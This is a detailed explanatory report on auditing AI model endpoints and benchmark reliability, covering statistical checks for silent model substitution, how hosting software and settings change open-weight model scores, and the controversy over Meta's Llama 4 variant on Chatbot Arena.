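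In tests on altered models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 at a cost of $67. Daily B3IT checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One could be checked against Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to the much newer Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

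B3IT needs a low temperature and a visible first token. It failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock because Bedrock hid the reasoning they produce before the answer. The published form of B3IT does not suit GPT-6 Astra either, because the model does not accept a custom temperature and evaluators cannot turn off its reasoning.

A slower approach works with ordinary answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models consistently pick some items more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. To build a reference, the researchers ask five such questions 1,000 times each through a trusted service. A later check repeats each question 50 times, for 250 requests in all.

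For each question, a chi-squared test compares the new answers with the reference and gives a p-value. The researchers then combine the five p-values p_j by computing

T = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(0.5 − p_j)], with a combined p-value of 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The formula gives great weight to a single clear difference. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the four contribute nothing to T and the combined p-value is still 0.005.

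Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, by secretly replacing each one with each of the others. For the four models they studied in more detail, a check of 250 requests was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. A check of GPT-6 Sol cost $0.035, so weekly checks would cost about $1.80 a year, plus an initial $0.69 for the reference.

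The method was designed to catch dishonest resellers, but an evaluator could adapt it for monitoring by collecting the reference from the vendor's own API when a benchmark starts. Miao and colleagues tested swaps between different models, so how well the method would detect a small update is unknown. They also changed settings while keeping the model the same. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the checks, while GPT-6 Sol often failed. Sensitivity to settings is partly useful to an evaluator, because a new hidden system prompt can affect scores too, but the evaluator could not tell from a failed check which part of the system had changed.

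| Check | What it needs | Use with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| system_fingerprint | Chat Completions | Deprecated, and absent from the Responses API |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | Not possible |
| B3IT | Low temperature and a visible first token | Not possible as published |
| Repeated simple choices | Text and a trusted reference | Possible in principle, but untested |
| Saved benchmark questions, asked again | Text and earlier results | Possible, but more expensive |

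A provider could also recognise any fixed set of test questions. It could send those questions, such as the letter "x" or a request to choose a colour, to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping two sets of questions, a public one that anyone can use to repeat the check and a private one that changes over time. If only the private set shows a change, the provider may have adapted to the public one.

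### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation would let a provider prove which system produced an answer. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents its operator cannot alter unnoticed. At startup, the environment computes a hash of the exact weights and serving configuration. It then signs each answer with a key tied to that hash. An evaluator can check the signature without seeing the weights, and any change to the weights or configuration produces a different attestation report.

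The burden falls mainly on the provider, which needs suitable hardware, a system for managing keys and considerable engineering work. Ristea and Mavroudis write that this kind of key management does not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale. Evaluators would also have to trust the provider to set the system up correctly, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation process could still cheat.

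Zero-knowledge proofs remove much of the need for that trust, because they let the provider prove that a particular model carried out the computation, without revealing the model. They are far too slow for a busy service. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

If OpenAI had attested every configuration behind gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in the spring of 2026, evaluators might have received a long list of valid reports, one for each variation in software or hardware. They would have known exactly when the configuration changed, but they would still have had to compare the model's answers to find out whether the change affected them.

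## The same open-weight model on different hosts

The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips to run, so evaluators usually send their questions to a host. Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, using models including GLM-4.6 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the resulting chart of 15 hosts. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. Noise between runs cannot explain a gap of 40 points.

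### Epoch AI's experiment

Epoch AI tested five models: GLM-4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (at all three reasoning effort levels), Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct 2507, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct. It varied only the host and averaged four runs, fewer than the 8 to 32 that evaluators more often use. It also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail tasks of tau-bench, using the same host for the agent and the model that plays the customer. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, paid for the runs on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

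Scores differed between hosts for every model, by varying amounts. Epoch AI traced the differences to these failures:

| Failure | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Refused requests because of rate limits, mainly for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off replies, although the model had not reached its token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
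| A lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras |
| An output limit too low for the test | For gpt-oss-120b, hosts such as Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras |
| Reasoning effort lost between OpenRouter and the host | Amazon Bedrock, for gpt-oss-120b |
| No complete reply within 10 minutes | A few replies, hosts not named |
| Endless repetition up to the token limit | Rare, hosts not named |

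Epoch AI dropped the hosts in the fourth row from the affected test because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to work through GPQA Diamond properly.

OpenRouter did not pass the correct reasoning effort to Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator could easily have published a score for each level without noticing that all three measured the same setting. Fireworks was among the best hosts for GLM-4.6 through its own API, but through OpenRouter it refused requests and cut replies short. A record that gives only "Fireworks" as the host does not show which route was used.

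Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, the more established model. Epoch AI has seen the same pattern at other releases, where hosts start with bugs and fix them over time. This affects independent evaluators because they want to test a model in the first days after its release.

### Counting failed requests

Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still ended in an error after three retries. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right when it can answer, and e the share that end in an error. If the errors fall on questions at random, then

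score = (1 − e) × p.

If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly, but 10% of requests fail and are scored as wrong, its score is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%. On GPQA Diamond, about 20 of the 198 questions would go unanswered, and the 8-point drop would be just large enough to be mistaken for a real difference between two models. Errors alone would lower the score from 80% to 40% only if half the requests failed.

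Retries remove brief faults but not lasting ones. If attempts failed independently, a 10% error rate after four attempts would require 56% of attempts to fail. Rate limits tend to reject many requests in a row, so a much smaller share of failed attempts could produce the same error rate.

Leaving out the failed questions can bias the score upward. Suppose a model's true score on the whole test is 80%, and the 10% of questions that fail are long problems, of which it would have answered only half correctly. It then gets 83% of the remaining questions right. Counting the failures as wrong gives 75%, so the two policies give the same model scores 8 points apart.

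Epoch AI's policy makes sense for comparing hosts, because a customer whose request fails gets no answer. It is a poor way to estimate what the model can do, and Epoch AI does not use it for its published scores. Evaluators also need to report the number of questions behind a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 334 problems would score 70% out of 477 and 67% out of 500.

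### Scaffolds and request interfaces

Epoch AI compared the effect of the host with the effects of two choices that evaluators control. The first is the scaffold, the software that runs an agent and supplies its prompts and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder reports that scores ranged from about 55% to 72% across both models and three scaffolds.

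Epoch AI considers the scaffold the largest influence in the setup of an agent benchmark, and the host the largest influence overall, especially for open-weight models. The two rankings come from different tests, and refused requests account for part of the host effect. An evaluator comparing models can run them all in one simple scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Measuring the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code, but tailoring the scaffold to each model makes comparisons harder and risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

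The second choice is the request interface. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead of Chat Completions, far less than the 23-point gain MiniMax reports on tau-bench. If both vendors' figures are right, sending every model the same generic request puts some vendors at a much greater disadvantage than others.

### How a chat template lost a thousand tool calls

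An evaluator can get a badly wrong result even with the right weights and no failed requests. A model receives a conversation as a single string. A *chat template*, a short program distributed with the weights, joins the messages into that string and adds markers to show who is speaking.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this step failed for Kimi K2 0905. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. An engineer tested vLLM 0.11.0 with 4,000 requests from Moonshot AI, which check whether the model calls outside tools at the right moments and in the right format. On Moonshot AI's own API, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid.

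The engineer found three causes. One was that the prompt lacked the final marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The template added this marker only if vLLM requested it through an option. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that the template function explicitly declared, and this one was undeclared. Another cause was that vLLM converted the text of empty earlier messages into a list, and the template copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.

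The third fault was in the parser, which turns the model's text back into a tool call. It accepted only labels such as "functions.search:2" and discarded a valid call labelled "search:2". Moonshot AI's API avoids the problem by rewriting old labels in the conversation before passing it to the model.

After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the same test on vLLM produced 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Most of the 318 invalid calls were to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot AI's API uses a component called the Enforcer to stop the model from generating such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. The official score therefore reflects both the weights and software that Moonshot AI had not published with them.

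Numerical precision is a better-known possible cause of differences between hosts. A host can save memory by *quantization*, storing each weight in, for example, 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4) instead of 16. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their FP8 versions. On MMLU, none lost more than half a point. The largest fall was on MATH, where Llama 3 8B went from 20.4% to 15.2%, while Llama 3 70B gained nearly 4 points on GPQA Diamond. Those two tests had only four runs each, so some of these changes may be noise. Still, quantization did far less damage here than the faulty template did to Kimi K2.

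### What pins an open-weight model

Evaluators who run the model themselves can fix nearly everything that changed in these cases. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, publishes the setups it uses as references. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives these details for GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Component | Reference setup |
|---|---|
| Repository and commit | zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash on Hugging Face, revision 46a050b |
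| Precision | FP8 for the weights and for the cache of text already processed |
| Inference software | SGLang 0.5.21, in a container image pinned by its hash |
| Hardware | Four Nvidia GB200 chips, CUDA 13.0 |
| Parsers | glm45 for reasoning, glm47 for tool calls |

The commit hash covers every file in the repository, usually including the chat template. When Moonshot AI corrected Kimi K2's template, the number of valid tool calls rose more than fourfold, but a hash of the weight files alone would not have changed. Evaluators who replace the template should save a copy of the replacement.

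Even in these careful records, the entries for GLM-5.3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 name a repository but no commit, so someone who downloads the files later could get a corrected template without knowing it.

An evaluator using someone else's host sees only the model's name and its reply, and must rely on the host for any other details. In Ristea and Mavroudis' terms, a name such as "GLM-4.6" is not a stable identifier if the context includes several hosts. Some hosts disclose their precision, but they rarely publish the commit, software version, template or parser.

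The evaluator also cannot see whether a host treats test traffic specially. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids hosts from identifying the company's requests or sending them to better hardware. It also requires hosts to confirm the model version and precision on request. The company compares results from its main account with those from independent test accounts. Most evaluators have no such agreement, and even this one depends on hosts answering honestly about what the accounts cannot reveal.

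### Model Equality Testing

A statistical test can at least show whether a host's replies differ from those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and compare two collections of text. Their measure of similarity, k(y, y′), counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If P is the distribution of the reference's replies to a prompt and Q the host's, the distance between them is

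MMD = E[k(P, P)] + E[k(Q, Q)] − 2 E[k(P, Q)],

where each term is the average similarity of two randomly drawn replies. If the systems are the same, replies match as often between the collections as within them, and the distance is zero.

Suppose each reply is a single token. The reference answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10%, while the host answers "A" 60% and "B" 40%. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the host with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. The evaluator then checks whether a distance this large could arise by chance. One way is to shuffle the replies between the two groups, as in log probability tracking.

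Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test detected quantization or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights.

*Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, covering four Llama models at nine hosts, and flagged 11. An endpoint was flagged only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's four, but none at Azure, Deepinfra or Together. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together and that the company did not see the results before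 publication. At the time, only Fireworks and Together disclosed optimisations that would alter a model's output. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some differences were large. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a flagged host might still score as well as the reference, since the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their HumanEval scores were.

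Cai and colleagues found three weaknesses in the test. On smaller models, its chance of detecting 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the rate of false alarms. This is far below the earlier median, which also covered watermarking and coarser 4-bit quantization. The test did better on larger models, but detection fell to about the false-alarm rate when one in five of the host's replies came from the quantized model. Legitimate differences in inference software could also produce a large distance, so a flag may reflect only a different way of adding numbers.

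Simpler checks worked less well. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several hosts and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. No host's reply matched the local one exactly. A classifier trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version was right about half the time.

A passing result in Model Equality Testing also covers only the prompts sampled, as Zhang and colleagues warn. They used the test as a second check on unofficial resellers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a host will change a benchmark score can measure that more directly by running a benchmark with a known result.

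### Moonshot AI's checks on Kimi hosts

Moonshot AI built such a test after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the 4,000 requests later used on vLLM and compares the replies with those of the official API. One measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other is an F1 score for whether the host calls a tool on the same requests:

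F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of requests on which both systems call a tool, FP the number on which only the host does, and FN the number on which only the official API does. The tests of Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025 show that the measures catch different faults:

| Where the model ran | Tool calls | Valid format | F1 against the official API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
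| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Together called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. AtlasCloud, Baseten and Volc also made valid calls between 72% and 73% of the time. Such similar rates suggest a common cause, probably the missing Enforcer. Groq's calls were all valid, but it made them on the wrong requests more often.

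An F1 score only slightly below Moonshot AI's threshold for accepting a host can come from a badly broken endpoint. Because the model answers partly at random, the company's own API scored only 84% when compared with itself, and 76% for K2 Thinking. The company accepted hosts above 80% and 73%, respectively. For K2 Thinking, the official API called a tool on 1,958 of 4,000 requests, so a broken system that called one on every request would still have an F1 of 66%. Chutes came close to doing that, with 3,657 calls and an F1 of 68%.

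Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier that the company released with Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the required settings, since misused settings had caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot AI's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. The verifier then runs two image tests, the tool-call test, a programming test that Moonshot AI has not released, and AIME 2025, whose long answers expose faults that short tests miss. The official API scores 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts with a limit of 98,304 tokens. A full check took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

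The verifier gives hosts a precise target and helps them find faults before customers do. But Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors by how closely they match its own service.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis compares hosted models with reference copies that it runs itself. An early comparison tested gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, with 32 runs per host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) called the results surprising. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a regular index, starting with three models. In the first round, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference copy.

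Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) appeared on 9 November and covers six models. Each endpoint takes three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, run 3 times; 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times; and 25 questions about long documents, run 25 times. The index is the average of the three scores as percentages of the reference's scores:

index = (100/3) × Σ (endpoint's score / reference's score).

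An endpoint counts as below the reference if its whole 95% confidence interval is under 100. The tests ran between 8 October and 4 November.

| Model | Endpoints below the reference | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 10 of 26 | 67.2 | 99.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 of 16 | 78.2 | 104.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 of 22 | 78.6 | 104.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 of 12 | 91.0 | 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 2 of 5 | 93.4 | 99.9 |
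| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 0 of 22 | 97.5 | 101.4 |
| All six models | 24 of 103 | 67.2 | 104.2 |

If all 103 endpoints matched the reference, chance alone would put two or three of them below it, far fewer than the 24 found here. Some faults probably also went undetected, because the margin of error on the index averages about 4 points either way. An endpoint that loses 3% of the model's accuracy could easily count as in line.

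Output limits lowered scores the most. One host of GLM-5.3 stopped replies at 16,384 tokens, and the model scored 7.6% on Humanity's Last Exam instead of 63.6%. Such an endpoint would have an index of about 71 even if it matched the reference on the other two tests. That index is weak evidence of how the endpoint handles ordinary short questions, where the limit might never matter.

On two hosts, GLM-5.3 Flash produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested settings and scored around 48.5% instead of 55.4%. This fault was less visible because neither host cut off any output. Both hosts of Muse Spark Open that scored below the reference returned text values, such as booking numbers, as numerals. This lowered their tool-calling scores by about 9 points and had almost no effect on their other scores. Timeouts and broken connections removed other long answers.

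Lower precision caused no clear loss in these tests. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash in FP4 scored between 97.2 and 104.2, in line with the FP8 reference. The results for DeepSeek's model also show that many hosts can serve the same weights with little difference in accuracy. An evaluator who sees a large drop should look for a token limit or a parsing fault before suspecting quantization.

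Some scores exceed 100, so the reference is not an upper limit. It can also have faults. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to correct the inference software's tool-call parser. Artificial Analysis's results also apply only to the date of the test, because a host can change its system the next day.

### The developer's service and private questions

The developer's own API is the obvious place to test an open-weight model, because another host's deviation can look like a weakness of the model. The developer knows the right template and settings, and has the most to lose from a faulty service. In the August index, DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above the reference.

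The drawback of using a developer's own service is that the developer receives the test questions. Epoch AI notes that these services often give weaker guarantees of data security than other hosts. If a developer keeps private questions and trains on them, later scores on that benchmark lose their meaning, and the evaluator may never find out. A leak would do no further harm to GPQA Diamond, whose questions are already public, but *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, would be expensive to replace.

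Several evaluators have therefore chosen other hosts. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the team behind the programming benchmark WeirdML, reports that Epoch AI, the evaluation group METR and the WeirdML team run private tests of Chinese open-weight models on third-party hosts that promise not to retain any data.

This protection may bias the results. The same post estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. It says that developers' training on public tests, or tuning to them, probably explains much of the difference. It adds that faulty hosts could also widen the private gap. Closed models run on systems their developers control or approve, whereas an open-weight model in the same private test may run on a host with a bad parser. The estimates cannot separate the two explanations, because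 both would make open-weight models look worse on private tests.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by first running public questions on the developer's API and on several hosts that retain no data, then sending the private questions only to a host whose results match the developer's. The public questions have to resemble the private ones in length and type of task, because a host that does well on short multiple-choice questions may still cut off a long proof, and one that answers mathematics problems well may mishandle tool calls. Epoch AI already tries to reproduce known scores on other hosts before relying on them, and says this laborious work is one of the main reasons its evaluations of open-weight models take so long.

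Evaluators can avoid both problems by running the model privately, but they then have to pay for hardware and get the template, parser and limits right themselves. Artificial Analysis used four GB200 chips for GLM-5.3 Flash and sixteen for Muse Spark Open. For a valuable private benchmark, renting that hardware for a day may be cheaper than writing new questions after a leak.

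## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it highlighted a score from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena), a website that ranks models by public vote. The score belonged to a different version of the model, which Meta had not released. Others therefore could not download the weights and repeat the test, as they normally can with an open-weight model.

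### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Arena writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers from the group LMSYS and UC Berkeley launched the Arena in May 2023 and funded it with gifts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 it was a company whose paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

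A model's plain share of wins would depend heavily on whether it met strong or weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. The site's method paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), applies it to language models. Each model i has a positive strength π_i, and the probability that voters prefer i to j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

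The software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts each strength π to a rating, R = 400 log₁₀ π plus a constant, on a scale like the one used in chess. A lead of 100 points means a strength ratio of 10^(100/400), or 1.78. Ignoring ties, the stronger model should win 1.78/2.78, or 64%, of the votes between the two.

This formula depends only on the ratios between models' strengths, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. Adding 50 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. The choice of opponents can also change the rating gaps between models, because Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength even though models handle some requests better than others.

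Suppose models B and C have the same rating, and voters prefer model X to B 64% of the time but split evenly between X and C. If X meets only B, its rating will be 100 points above both. If it meets only C, all three will have the same rating. If it meets each equally often, it will win 57% of its votes and its rating will be about 49 points higher than theirs.

According to Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the software now reweights votes so that sampling rates do not bias the ratings. Adding or removing a model can still change another model's rating, because it changes the set of opponents.

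### Two versions of Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and released the weights of two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. This placed it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found fine print in Meta's materials describing the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality".

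Within three days the Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles (paired comparisons) and promised to test the released weights. The ranks below come from The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

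| | Experimental variant | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | Not released | Free to download |
| Tuning for the Arena | Yes | None, according to Meta's chief executive |
| Rank | 2nd | 32nd on 12 April |
| Rank adjusted for style | 5th | Not reported |

In the published battles, the variant gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The style adjustment is meant to remove the advantage of length and formatting. The variant fell only three places with the adjustment applied, so those two features probably explain only part of its lead over the released model. The ranks also somewhat exaggerate the difference, because many neighbouring models had nearly equal ratings.

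Meta did not dispute that the two versions differed. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw to hosts that had not yet got their systems working properly. Such faults can't explain a difference that came from Meta's own tuning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

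The experimental variant had a dated identifier, and nothing suggests that Meta changed the model behind it. Pinning that identifier could not have helped readers, because nobody outside the Arena could send requests to it. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that earned it.

The Arena shares the responsibility. Its rules, which LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 and updated that May, limited the leaderboard to models that third parties could use through open weights, an API or a public service. Taken literally, this limit excluded the experimental variant, although The Verge wrote that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules.

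In its April statement, the Arena said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in force by mid-2025, required services built by third parties to stay unchanged while they were on the leaderboard, but had no such rule for a developer's own model. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a score listed before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

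### The wider charge

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. It combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the paper disclosed this interest.

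The Arena's public data left out battles with unreleased models. To find these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Including the Arena's separate image ranking brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

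Models sometimes name the wrong company when asked who made them, so their answers are weak evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have misattributed some variants. The Arena did confirm that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", as quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 kept the figure of 27, but its abstract attributed it to "one provider".

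A company could withdraw its weaker variants without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues also estimated how unevenly the Arena treated models in other respects:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Highest share of one day's battles for a single model | Google and OpenAI, up to 34%; xAI, 22.0%; Meta, 17.9%; Reka, 3.3% |
| Share of all Arena data | OpenAI, 20.4%; Google, 19.2%; 83 open-weight models together, 29.7%; 41 open-source models together, 8.9% |
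| Models the Arena had stopped showing, or nearly so | 205 of 243, though it officially listed only 47 |
| The same, by type of model | Proprietary, 80%; open-weight, 87.8%; open-source, 89% |

More battles give a developer more data, though they don't in themselves raise a rating. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt users send that model. These prompts help predict later ones. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

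To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% over the model trained without it. The improvement did not carry over to the knowledge test MMLU, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

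Removing models from the Arena can distort ratings because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that left the Arena in 2023 would have missed the prompts it handled best. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the final order of all four. If removals split the models into two groups with no battles between them, Bradley-Terry could not place the groups on a common scale. Singh and colleagues showed this risk only in simulation and did not establish that the real Arena had split.

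### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these findings:

| Charge | The Arena's answer |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy allowed private testing | The policy had been public since March 2024 |
| Large companies got special treatment | Any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for; Cohere had tested 9 since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
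| Private testing could add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero |
| Identical copies of a model got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlapped |
| Open-source models had only 8.8% of the data | Open models of all kinds had 40.9% |
| Arena data could improve performance by 112% | The test was ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and a language model as judge |
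| Some companies' models appeared more often | The site showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users |

Each side was partly right on the first point. The 2024 policy described anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results shared only with the provider, but it did not mention testing many variants at once. In its reply, the Arena promised to state explicitly that this was allowed. A small lab that read the old policy might not have known it could submit ten variants and publish one.

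Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to the Arena's 40.9%. Their 8.8% figure covers only open-source models. By their count, the two groups together made up about half of the 243 models, so open models received less data per model than proprietary ones, but the imbalance is much smaller than 8.8% suggests.

The Arena's objection to the 112% figure is also fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from models built in the usual way and may not hold for one trained on Arena prompts, so the gain with human voters could be much smaller. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that access to the prompts helps a developer do well on similar ones.

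The Arena confirmed that it sampled the leading models more often. Its 2024 method paper had instead proposed choosing the pairs whose votes would reduce uncertainty fastest, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was doing this.

### The best of ten equal variants

The main dispute was over how much a company gains by testing many variants and publishing the best score. Suppose a company tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of R. The measured rating of variant k is R + e_k, where the errors e_k are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of them is not. For ten variants,

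E[highest measured rating] = R + 1.54σ.

σ depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. Near 50%, one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points, so σ is 1.58/0.144, or about 11 rating points. With 3,000 votes, σ is about 6.3 points. These figures ignore ties and any error in the opponents' ratings.

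| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, in units of σ | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

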